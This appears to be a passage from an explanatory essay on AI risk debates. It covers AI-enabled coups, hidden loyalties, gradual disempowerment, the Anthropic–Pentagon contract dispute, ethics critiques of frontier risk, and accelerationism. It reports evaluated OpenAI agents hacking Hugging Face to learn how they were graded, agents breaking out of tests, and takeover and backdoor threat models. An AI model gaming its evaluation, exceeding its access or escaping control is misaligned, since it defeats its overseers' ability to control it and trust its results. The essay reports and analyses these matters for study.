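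Exclusive access requires no tampering. Companies already use some unreleased models internally. If a company automated AI research, its systems could improve so quickly that no competitor, regulator or army could match its planning, persuasion or weapons design. 80,000 Hours also lists a hacking route, in which a group with a strong advantage in cyberattacks disables many military systems at once or turns them against their owners.

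Even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions, and 80,000 Hours accepts that capturing one institution may fall far short of controlling the future. A successful coup in one large country would still be a disaster for the people who live there. It would also be hard to reverse, because strikes don't work when nobody needs the strikers' labour, and a dictator's death changes little if AI systems continue to enforce his policies.

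The safeguards follow from the same steps. Developers can train models to follow the law and refuse to help with power grabs, and can try to break the written specifications for a model's behaviour before relying on them. Auditors can search models for hidden loyalties, and better information security makes these harder to insert. Several institutions, such as a legislature and independent auditors, can have access to the most capable systems so that no one has sole access. 80,000 Hours adds stronger protection for whistleblowers, data centres in democracies outside the United States, and carefully written contracts between AI companies and governments. The profile acknowledges that a person who already holds authority may simply remove the safeguards.

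### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, three months before the coup paper. In it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation "without any coordinated power-seeking", through many separate decisions to use AI in place of a person.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because both have needed human beings in order to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A café's customers can buy coffee mostly because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, then by default that money stops going mainly to workers, and the economy has less reason to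 produce what they want.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which are funded by revenue such as oil money. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Automated police and soldiers would also replace the people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI companions and AI-written news could come to shape what people believe, including any objections they have to that influence.

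Competition drives all of this. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that relies on human administrators falls behind its rivals. The effects also spread between areas. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer direct events, from an extreme one, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing either.

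| | Takeover by misaligned AI | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | AI systems | A small group of people | AI systems and the institutions that run on them |
| Does anyone need to plan it? | The AI systems pursue power | Yes, people do | No |
| Would AI that reliably does what its operators want prevent it? | Largely | No, and it could help the plotters | No |
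| Proposed remedies | Alignment research, testing, a halt | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access, limits on leaders | Measuring and protecting human influence |

The third row shows why both papers mattered to a community that had spent two decades on alignment. Solving alignment completely would leave two of the three dangers in place, and could even make a coup more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that a would-be dictator may hesitate to use AI he suspects is misaligned, for fear that it will turn on him. Better alignment would give him less reason to hesitate. A reckless plotter, however, might go ahead with systems he could not control, and his coup would then give misaligned AI a chance to take power.

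Gradual disempowerment has fared less well as a prediction. The August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* examines this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both assume technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because building advanced AI takes vast sums, stable supply chains and political permission, and a society in which most people are losing their income might not keep providing them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that in the mild version, where people grow richer but lose influence, nobody has a reason to interrupt that progress.

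### How far the concern spread

Davidson's own work shows the change. He had studied takeoff speeds, or how quickly AI would advance from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. By August 2025, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), introduced the threat of coups as his more recent subject. The topics are connected because a fast takeoff might put one developer far ahead of everyone else, so he could change subject without giving up any belief about how AI will develop.

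The 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration brought the idea to a wider audience. Hadshar (2025) first published it in April, the same month as the coup paper, and updated it in December. In a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, she described it as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. 80,000 Hours gave the problem its highest priority rating. By July 2026 the organisation listed it among its "core problems", alongside power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics. Its "emerging priorities" included gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse of AI, a much older concern.

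80,000 Hours exists to tell people which problems to work on, so this is good evidence of a changed agenda. But the profile still ranks takeover by AI itself as the top problem. It also advises most readers against working directly on power concentration for now, because clumsy work could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a race to seize it before others do.

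According to the profile, a few dozen people worked on the issue at a handful of organisations, and fewer did so full-time. As of September 2025, the profile listed only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. MIRI alone expected to spend almost twice that in 2025. The profile also reported that more private funding was available.

Researchers who classify risks quickly took up the gradual version. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate category. It describes the risk as unintentional and spread over many actors, and traces one path from capable AI to job losses to people who cannot afford to live. Developers can do little about such a risk when they build a model, so most of the prevention the paper proposes comes later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

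AI companies' policies address only part of the coup argument. OpenAI published national security principles in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI states that its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These terms restrain the customer but not OpenAI's own leaders, who have the earliest access to its best models and whom the coup argument also treats as possible plotters.

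### Remedies that pull against each other

Several older safety proposals would leave fewer developers in control of advanced AI. Many people in the safety community had worried about companies racing one another and about terrorists obtaining dangerous models, and having fewer developers and tighter security would help with both. The coup argument makes the same measures look risky because they concentrate control of AI.

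Suppose the US government merges the country's leading AI developers into one secret, heavily guarded project, and allows only its staff to use the most capable models.

The merger would probably reduce the risk of misalignment. Developers could spend six more months on tests without losing customers to a domestic rival, and 80,000 Hours accepts that such competition is a major reason to expect companies to neglect safety. The gain would be smaller if a Chinese project were close behind. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from finding faults that the staff had missed.

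The effect on misuse is clearer. Someone who wants help designing a pathogen can't get it from a model they can't access, and one guarded site is easier to defend than five companies. The remaining danger would come from the staff and anyone who recruited them.

The plan would give someone plotting to seize power much of what they need. The project has exclusive access by design, outsiders can't inspect its systems, and no domestic rival has anything comparable. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the government fears China and puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, which subtly favour Apex. Its executives become strong enough to take over the council but never do, because by 2035 their systems already steer every major decision.

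An amended plan could give Congress, the courts and independent auditors their own access to the models. This would make power less concentrated and probably reduce misalignment risk, since an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty might find an aim that nobody intended. Misuse risk would rise a little, because each additional person with access could leak or steal something. Releasing the models to the public would spread power further but remove most of the protection against misuse. The d/acc programme, which puts defensive and decentralised technology first, also favours spreading power.

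80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower other AI risks overall. A single ruler would have no rivals to race against, but the contest to become that ruler could make everyone reckless. A remedy for concentration can also shift the risk from one group to another. For example, stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials.

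The profile's list of remedies omits a halt to superintelligence, which MIRI favours. If it held, no company or government would have the AI workforce that a coup requires, and the trade-off between secrecy and access would matter much less. But the halt would have to bind armies as well as companies, because a military exemption would recreate the secret project.

### Probability, novelty and priority

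80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power likely enough "to be very concerning" but far from guaranteed. This judgement depends on a chain of uncertain events, with little history to check it against. Democracies occasionally turn into dictatorships, but coups almost never happen in mature ones. According to the coup argument, this record will stop being a guide once AI can replace soldiers and officials, so past stability and past coups are only weak evidence for or against the argument.

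The argument's weakest assumption is probably that one company will have a large lead. If several companies keep up with one another, a plotter at one of them faces rivals with equally good AI, and hidden loyalties are easier to discover. 80,000 Hours accepts that automating AI research might speed up progress only slightly or not at all, and that competition could give ordinary people steadily better models. It also expects voters, courts and journalists to defend their own power if they can tell what is happening. The objection applies less to openly loyal military systems, since a head of state can order those without being ahead of anyone in AI.

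Much of the work on AI and concentrated power overlaps with competition law and constitutional law. Transparency rules, whistleblower protection and limits on executive authority would be familiar to lawyers who work on democratic decline, and 80,000 Hours says that governments, courts, universities and civil society already do a great deal against more moderate concentrations of power. But this work is partly about concentrations far larger than today's, when no company earns even 1 percent of the world's income. It also covers threats that competition law could miss. Competition authorities ask whether a company can raise prices or shut out rivals. A company with a modest market share could pass that test and still sell an army a system with a hidden loyalty, and breaking the company up would not remove the loyalty from systems it had already sold.

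Critics of corporate power raised part of this concern first, with ethics researchers asking for years whether AI companies' power threatens democracy. Economists were also early, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz when they note that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people. The safety researchers added an account of how obedient machines could remove the need for soldiers' and officials' consent, along with technical remedies such as audits for hidden loyalties. Both camps now worry about who controls AI, but the safety researchers still hold that AI may soon be capable enough for all this to happen, a premise many ethics researchers reject.

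### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over a military contract raised many of these questions in practice. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, drawing on Anthropic's later court petition, reports that in September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

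Anthropic's chief executive explained the two exceptions on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He began by supporting the use of AI to defend democracies and listed what Claude already did for the military, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. He objected to domestic surveillance on grounds of liberty. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. He wrote that, to the extent that this is legal, the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

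Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He thought that weapons which choose and attack targets without human involvement might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not dependable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. This is close to the premise that human soldiers are a safeguard, but he doesn't mention coups, and his main argument would no longer apply if the technology improved enough.

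Amodei also wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. A senior official had told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", Scientific American reports. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

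The designation letter arrived on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to challenge the designation in court and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. He apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post, saying it did not reflect his considered views. He kept both exceptions and repeated that operational decisions belong to the military, not to private companies.

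Two courts then reached different results because the department had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorised military tasks.

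That fear resembles the worry about hidden loyalties in the coup argument, because in both cases an army depends on AI whose behaviour a private supplier controls. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw an important difference. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her objection that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A customer can go elsewhere if the supplier announces a limit in advance, but not if a loyalty is hidden. A model that refuses certain orders is also one of the safeguards that people worried about coups want, and the ruling lets the department exclude a supplier for providing it.

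The dispute also exposes a gap in the proposal to train AI to follow the law. The department wanted AI for "any lawful use", and a law-following model would comply. Amodei complained that the law permits too much surveillance. But if companies set stricter limits themselves, unelected executives decide what an elected government's army may do. Both options would worry someone who fears concentrated power, which is a reason to have legislators write the limits.

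Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

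None of this visibly changed either side's mind. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the public quarrel began, and it defended the remaining two throughout. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview from 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He objected to more than the two remaining restrictions, saying that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The two sides therefore still disagreed about both what Anthropic had refused and whether it should have refused it.

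Others used the case to support their own positions. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the government's public break with Anthropic, and in July it described contract limits similar to the ones that had got Anthropic excluded. If that description is accurate, the department may have objected less to the limits on the two uses than to not having the final say over them. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to leave the ruling in place. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that it cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world, which had become an argument for letting the government decide how to use the technology.

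## Ethics researchers' writings on frontier risk

Ethics researchers had criticised the power of AI companies for years before the safety community started writing about coups. Since 2022 some of them have also taken up the safety community's subject, *frontier risk*, meaning large-scale danger from the most capable general AI systems. Some accept that AI could destroy civilisation but expect it to do so through the harms they already study. Others doubt the forecasts of superintelligence but still make proposals for governing advanced AI. Some refuse to discuss the danger on the safety community's terms because they think doing so helps the companies.

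### Small harms that add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this separation is a mistake. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system gets out of control and, in one abrupt event, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Her alternative is *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These harms include manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and unemployment, the usual subjects of ethics research.

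The mechanism comes from systems analysis, which traces how trouble spreads through connected parts. The process starts with a local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model. The effects spread to connected systems, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a financial market. They then strengthen one another, because one system builds on another's faulty output, or because a government answers resistance to surveillance with more surveillance. Eventually society nears a threshold beyond which even a small disturbance changes all of it.

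An invented example shows why the interaction matters. Suppose a country can recover from any shock of size 10 or less. Five AI-related harms each reduce that capacity by 1, leaving 5. But people who no longer trust the news also ignore official advice, so the economy takes longer to repair, which reduces capacity by another 2. Someone who only added up the five harms would expect the country to recover from a shock of size 4, but that shock exceeds the remaining capacity of 3.

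Kasirzadeh's own illustration is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

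Bristow and colleagues had traced much of the quarrel between the camps to disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who puts that probability at zero can still fear accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh departs from the ethics package of 2022 by accepting existential risk as a proper subject and seeing value in research on how superintelligence might fail. She keeps the package's list of harms and asks for equal attention to how they compound.

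It is less clear why the collapse would be permanent, since earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global. But most economies recovered from it. Interconnection explains how quickly a collapse could spread, but it also lets less affected regions send help. She does not estimate a probability or say where the thresholds lie, and she calls for simulations to refine the idea.

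A year later, safety researchers described a slow catastrophe of their own, which they called gradual disempowerment. In that scenario, people lose influence over the economy and the state, though both may keep working smoothly, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario both break down. She proposes central controls for decisive risk, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of sector regulators who share data and watch for threats to the whole system, much as financial regulators do. A safety researcher could support both proposals and still reject giving the two risks equal priority, because stronger privacy law would not stop a misaligned superintelligence that a company might build within a few years.

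The philosopher Vredenburgh also uses the distinction, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, to argue that many people in the safety debate consider too few ways an existential threat could arise. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described a similar pattern in 2026, after several companies reported that their AI agents had broken out of tests. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he suggests that swarms of agents, each posing little risk, may become harmful only over time and in aggregate. He also thinks people may not keep collective control of such agents. These views go well beyond the ethics package of 2022, which Joseph may never have held.

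In a 2023 article in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms people define AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite the article among recent calls for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. On this approach, testing a model by itself can't establish that it is safe, because safety also depends on who uses it, on whom, and whether those people can object. Lazar and Nelson thus ask the safety community the ethics researchers' old question of who decides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that safety researchers have mostly answered such calls by adding ethical concerns alongside their own, without integrating the two.

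### "AI as Normal Technology" and its revisions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for exposing AI products that don't work, the subject of their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In April 2025 they turned to superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

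They argue that inventions take time to have large effects. Narayanan gives an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website. Researchers invent a capability, such as a large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. A few individuals use the product to create simple apps, and people adapt more fully only later. Delays can occur at each stage, and a model that does well in tests may still be too unreliable to make a useful product. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says the big effects will take decades. He also calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad people are researching them.

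If he is right, governments have time to respond to harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for terrorism or cyberwar, or in ordinary business in ways that worsen inequality. They want to make society more resilient by preventing concentrations of power, often by making powerful AI more widely available. Many safety researchers instead want fewer people to have access to it.

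Because of the essay's success, Narayanan and Kapoor decided to write more about AI's medium-term future and less about its present harms. They announced the change in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) and renamed their newsletter accordingly. They were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had increased interest in the essay, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if an update to one product changed their view of AI's whole trajectory.

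In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that the company was evaluating got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The incident tested Narayanan and Kapoor's own view, and in September they responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and evaluating a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity.

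The point about evaluation weakens the argument from slow adoption. Slow adoption delays a product's benefits and many of its harms, but an agent that breaks out of a test can do damage before it has any customers. The 2025 essay said people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, whereas the 2026 essay says control is unsolved and urgently needs investment.

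Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean measures outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach, whereas alignment changes the model itself. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Cybersecurity specialists had mostly blamed the incident on negligence, while many safety researchers saw it as a crisis for alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and with the safety community that new technical and policy measures are urgent.

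But they have kept the framework. They reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and prefer defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also say the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only detected incidents are recorded. The safety community has long argued that a capable system with dangerous aims would hide them.

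*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply from the safety side, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people, including the reply's own writer, would like it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it is little evidence about AI. The more important disagreement is over whether control can keep up. Many safety researchers expect incidents to become much more damaging as agents learn to reason covertly, while Narayanan and Kapoor are "cautiously optimistic" that with the right investment and policies control can keep pace. The two sides can therefore support much of the same work while disagreeing about how well it will turn out.

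Narayanan and Kapoor have moved away from the ethics package's focus on harms already happening and now treat loss of control over agents as an urgent problem. They still want accountability from companies and still doubt predictions of superintelligence. *At a glance*, their own selection of essays, includes one from 2024 that calls probabilities of existential risk too unreliable to inform policy. Another, from May 2026, is about whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and its subtitle warns against skipping "the hard work of AI governance".

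The AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power over AI, also takes large-scale danger seriously but doubts talk of extinction. Its co-founder Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as Häggström notes. In the 2024 paper *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Whittaker complain that policymakers concentrate on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The three worry more about the commercial models that armed forces already use for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. These models can expose personal data to enemies and give attackers new ways into military systems.

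They propose keeping commercial models and personal data out of military AI, which would go much further than Anthropic's two exceptions. AI Now has therefore extended the ethics package to national security while still distrusting the companies and preferring documented uses to forecasts.

### Refusing the subject

Gebru and Émile Torres reject both the safety agenda and the project it is meant to make safe. In 2024 they published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, named for the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements look forward to a radically better future through technology, and several supplied the safety community with people and ideas.

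Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything, so a promise of "safe" general AI means little. They say companies pursue such a system anyway because the TESCREAL movements made it seem an obvious goal, and they trace those movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the discriminatory attitudes of that tradition persist, and the language of safety helps companies evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than general AI.

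The safety community's own records give this history some support. MIRI began as a project to bring superintelligence sooner, still thinks never building it would be a tragedy, and is led by people who hope to enhance human intelligence. Häggström concedes that the heads of leading AI laboratories sign warnings about extinction and race ahead anyway. But he calls much of the paper "grievance archaeology", and the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether a misaligned machine would kill people.

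Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting short a quotation from Hinton. Hinton had said that the prospect of machines much smarter than people worried him more than bias and discrimination, but added that those problems were already happening and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second part, so Hinton seems to dismiss both problems.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is close to the safety community's. MIRI also says that nobody knows how to make a general AI system safe, and ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would still allow the narrow systems that Gebru and Torres recommend. But in Häggström's account, Torres distrusts even the safety people who now call for a slowdown, and expects them to join the race once they think alignment is solved. Gebru and Torres have kept the ethics package's concern with discrimination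 and its distrust of companies, but have widened their criticism from particular harmful systems to the whole attempt to build general AI.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, present their case to a wider audience in *The AI Con* (2025). Bender co-wrote the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, and in 2023 she and Hanna both signed a critical reply to the letter calling for a six-month pause. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. In their view, predictions of doom and of paradise both promote a machine that doesn't exist, and both draw attention away from people who lose work, privacy or decent public services. They encourage readers to ridicule the hype and, where they can, to refuse the products. Their beliefs about the danger have hardly changed since 2022, but the public would have to do more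 to refuse the products than to support the older demand for regulation and accountability.

Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He offers some psychological explanations, including that speakers open their talks with jokes about science fiction so often that they come to believe their own dismissals. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. It also resembles what he dislikes in the TESCREAL paper, because it explains why opponents hold a belief without showing that the belief is false.

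Some critics do give a substantive reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 ethics paper for the argument that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. The Hugging Face attack makes that argument harder to defend for the newest agents. But it also supports the critics' complaint that careless companies are the immediate problem, so people who already believed either account could see it as confirmation.

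Some ethics researchers continued to reject the focus on frontier risk after the summer. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote on 28 September that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion that month. He attributed this to the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and said it seemed to happen at least once a year. Sinha considers the panic over rogue machines and the utopian hype equally misleading, because the language of both misdirects public concern and harms lawmaking.

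Two months later, Watters (2026) criticised Narayanan and Kapoor, themselves sceptics of superintelligence, in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on AI in education. She pointed out that calling AI "normal" is, at least rhetorically, very different from their earlier attack on snake oil. A teacher who wants to keep chatbots out of a classroom gains little from hearing that AI resembles electricity, which no school refuses. The essays by Sinha and Watters are not evidence of how Gebru, Torres, Bender or Hanna responded to the incidents, but they show that the position still had active defenders.

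### How far these authors speak for their field

Well-known authors are a poor sample of ethics researchers. Editors and journalists notice people who take a clear position on extinction, while most of the field writes about other things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified more than 3,500 papers from both fields and found that 95.4 percent did not engage substantively with the other field. A researcher who studies how people can appeal against an automated decision may have strong views on superintelligence and never publish them.

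It is also hard to say who belongs to the field. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, ask who counts as an AI ethicist and what qualifications one should have. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, while Kasirzadeh works across both fields and by 2026 was also affiliated with Google DeepMind. Including these three makes the field look like it is adapting to the safety agenda rather than mostly refusing it.

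There is even less evidence that researchers changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have published dated statements on the same questions and say which ones they got wrong. Kasirzadeh's paper shows that someone familiar with social harms can make a case for existential risk, but it doesn't show that she once rejected that case. Newcomers may also have held such views before they joined the field.

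### A shared association and a proposed alliance

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) takes its name from both the safety and ethics camps. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes its annual conference as a meeting place for researchers from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. They include a substantial group of technical safety researchers, whom the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES don't attract in the same way.

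Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly from people who attended the conference in 2026. Of these, 32 did mostly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on moral questions. Almost all saw value in research with human subjects, but the technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated across disciplines less often. The old difference over which evidence to trust therefore persisted at a conference the camps shared. Contact between the camps is probably weaker in the wider field, since people who attend such a conference have already shown some interest in the other side.

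Häggström argues that AI safety and AI ethics researchers should be allies, because both think AI needs caution and accelerationists play down the concerns of both. He takes his main argument from a December 2022 post by Scott Alexander. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards to make it produce racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared death from AI had the same problem, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs".

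*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for a similarly broad coalition. It argues that preventing extinction and preventing lesser harms require much the same actions, so people can be allies even if they disagree widely about the harms. Häggström, himself a safety advocate, concedes that his side should rely less in public on the interests of people thousands of years from now and simply say that everyone alive today is at risk.

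Such an alliance might support some of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed after the Hugging Face attack. Company liability and better control of agents would help against both systems that deceive their operators and systems that mistreat their users. The allies would find it harder to agree on open models, which spread power but also make misuse harder to prevent. A ban on superintelligence might also divide them, since many ethics researchers think superintelligence is imaginary.

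Torres would expect the safety community to be only a temporary ally, and Häggström cannot rule that out. But ethics researchers could benefit from working with the safety community without trusting it indefinitely, since a liability law would remain in force after the alliance ended unless legislators repealed it.

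## Manifestos and government policy: accelerationism becomes a political identity

When ChatGPT appeared, the accelerationists, against whom Häggström proposed his alliance, were mostly investors and anonymous Twitter users and belonged to no party. By 2025 some of them were advising the US President, and by autumn 2026 he was calling fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax.

### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

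In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a new movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. Several people replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) answered that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a theory in physics that matter exposed to a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and disperses it. Life does this, they argue, and intelligence helps life do it better. They consider capitalism a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources to whoever uses them well. They conclude that growth follows the "will of the universe" and that people should speed it up.

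Jezos and bayeslord make a case against regulation that doesn't depend on their physics. They argue that regulators see only part of a complicated economy and predict the rest with simple models. They add that rules reduce variety, and they invoke the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within it. They conclude that a market where people try many uses of a new technology will adapt better than one where officials choose the uses in advance.

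The weakest step is inferring what people ought to do from what the universe favours. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because nature will recycle her nutrients. The argument about variety is better, but selection works by eliminating failures, which helps only if the population survives them, as it would a failed app but might not a misaligned superintelligence.

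The investor Marc Andreessen gave the movement a more conventional justification in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, since populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He promises that the machines will work for people, whereas Beff, who considered himself a post-humanist, expected intelligence to leave biology behind as it spread to the stars.

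Andreessen still named Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He also listed ideas that he blamed for six decades of "demoralization", and the list on the website of his firm, a16z, includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". He dismissed the concerns of both safety and ethics researchers, who had spent years arguing over whose concerns deserved attention.

### Three arguments and their best objections

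Andreessen's main argument is about growth. He thinks AI could prevent many common deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down would lead to deaths that he calls "a form of murder". Citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, he adds that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates, while everyone else gets the rest.

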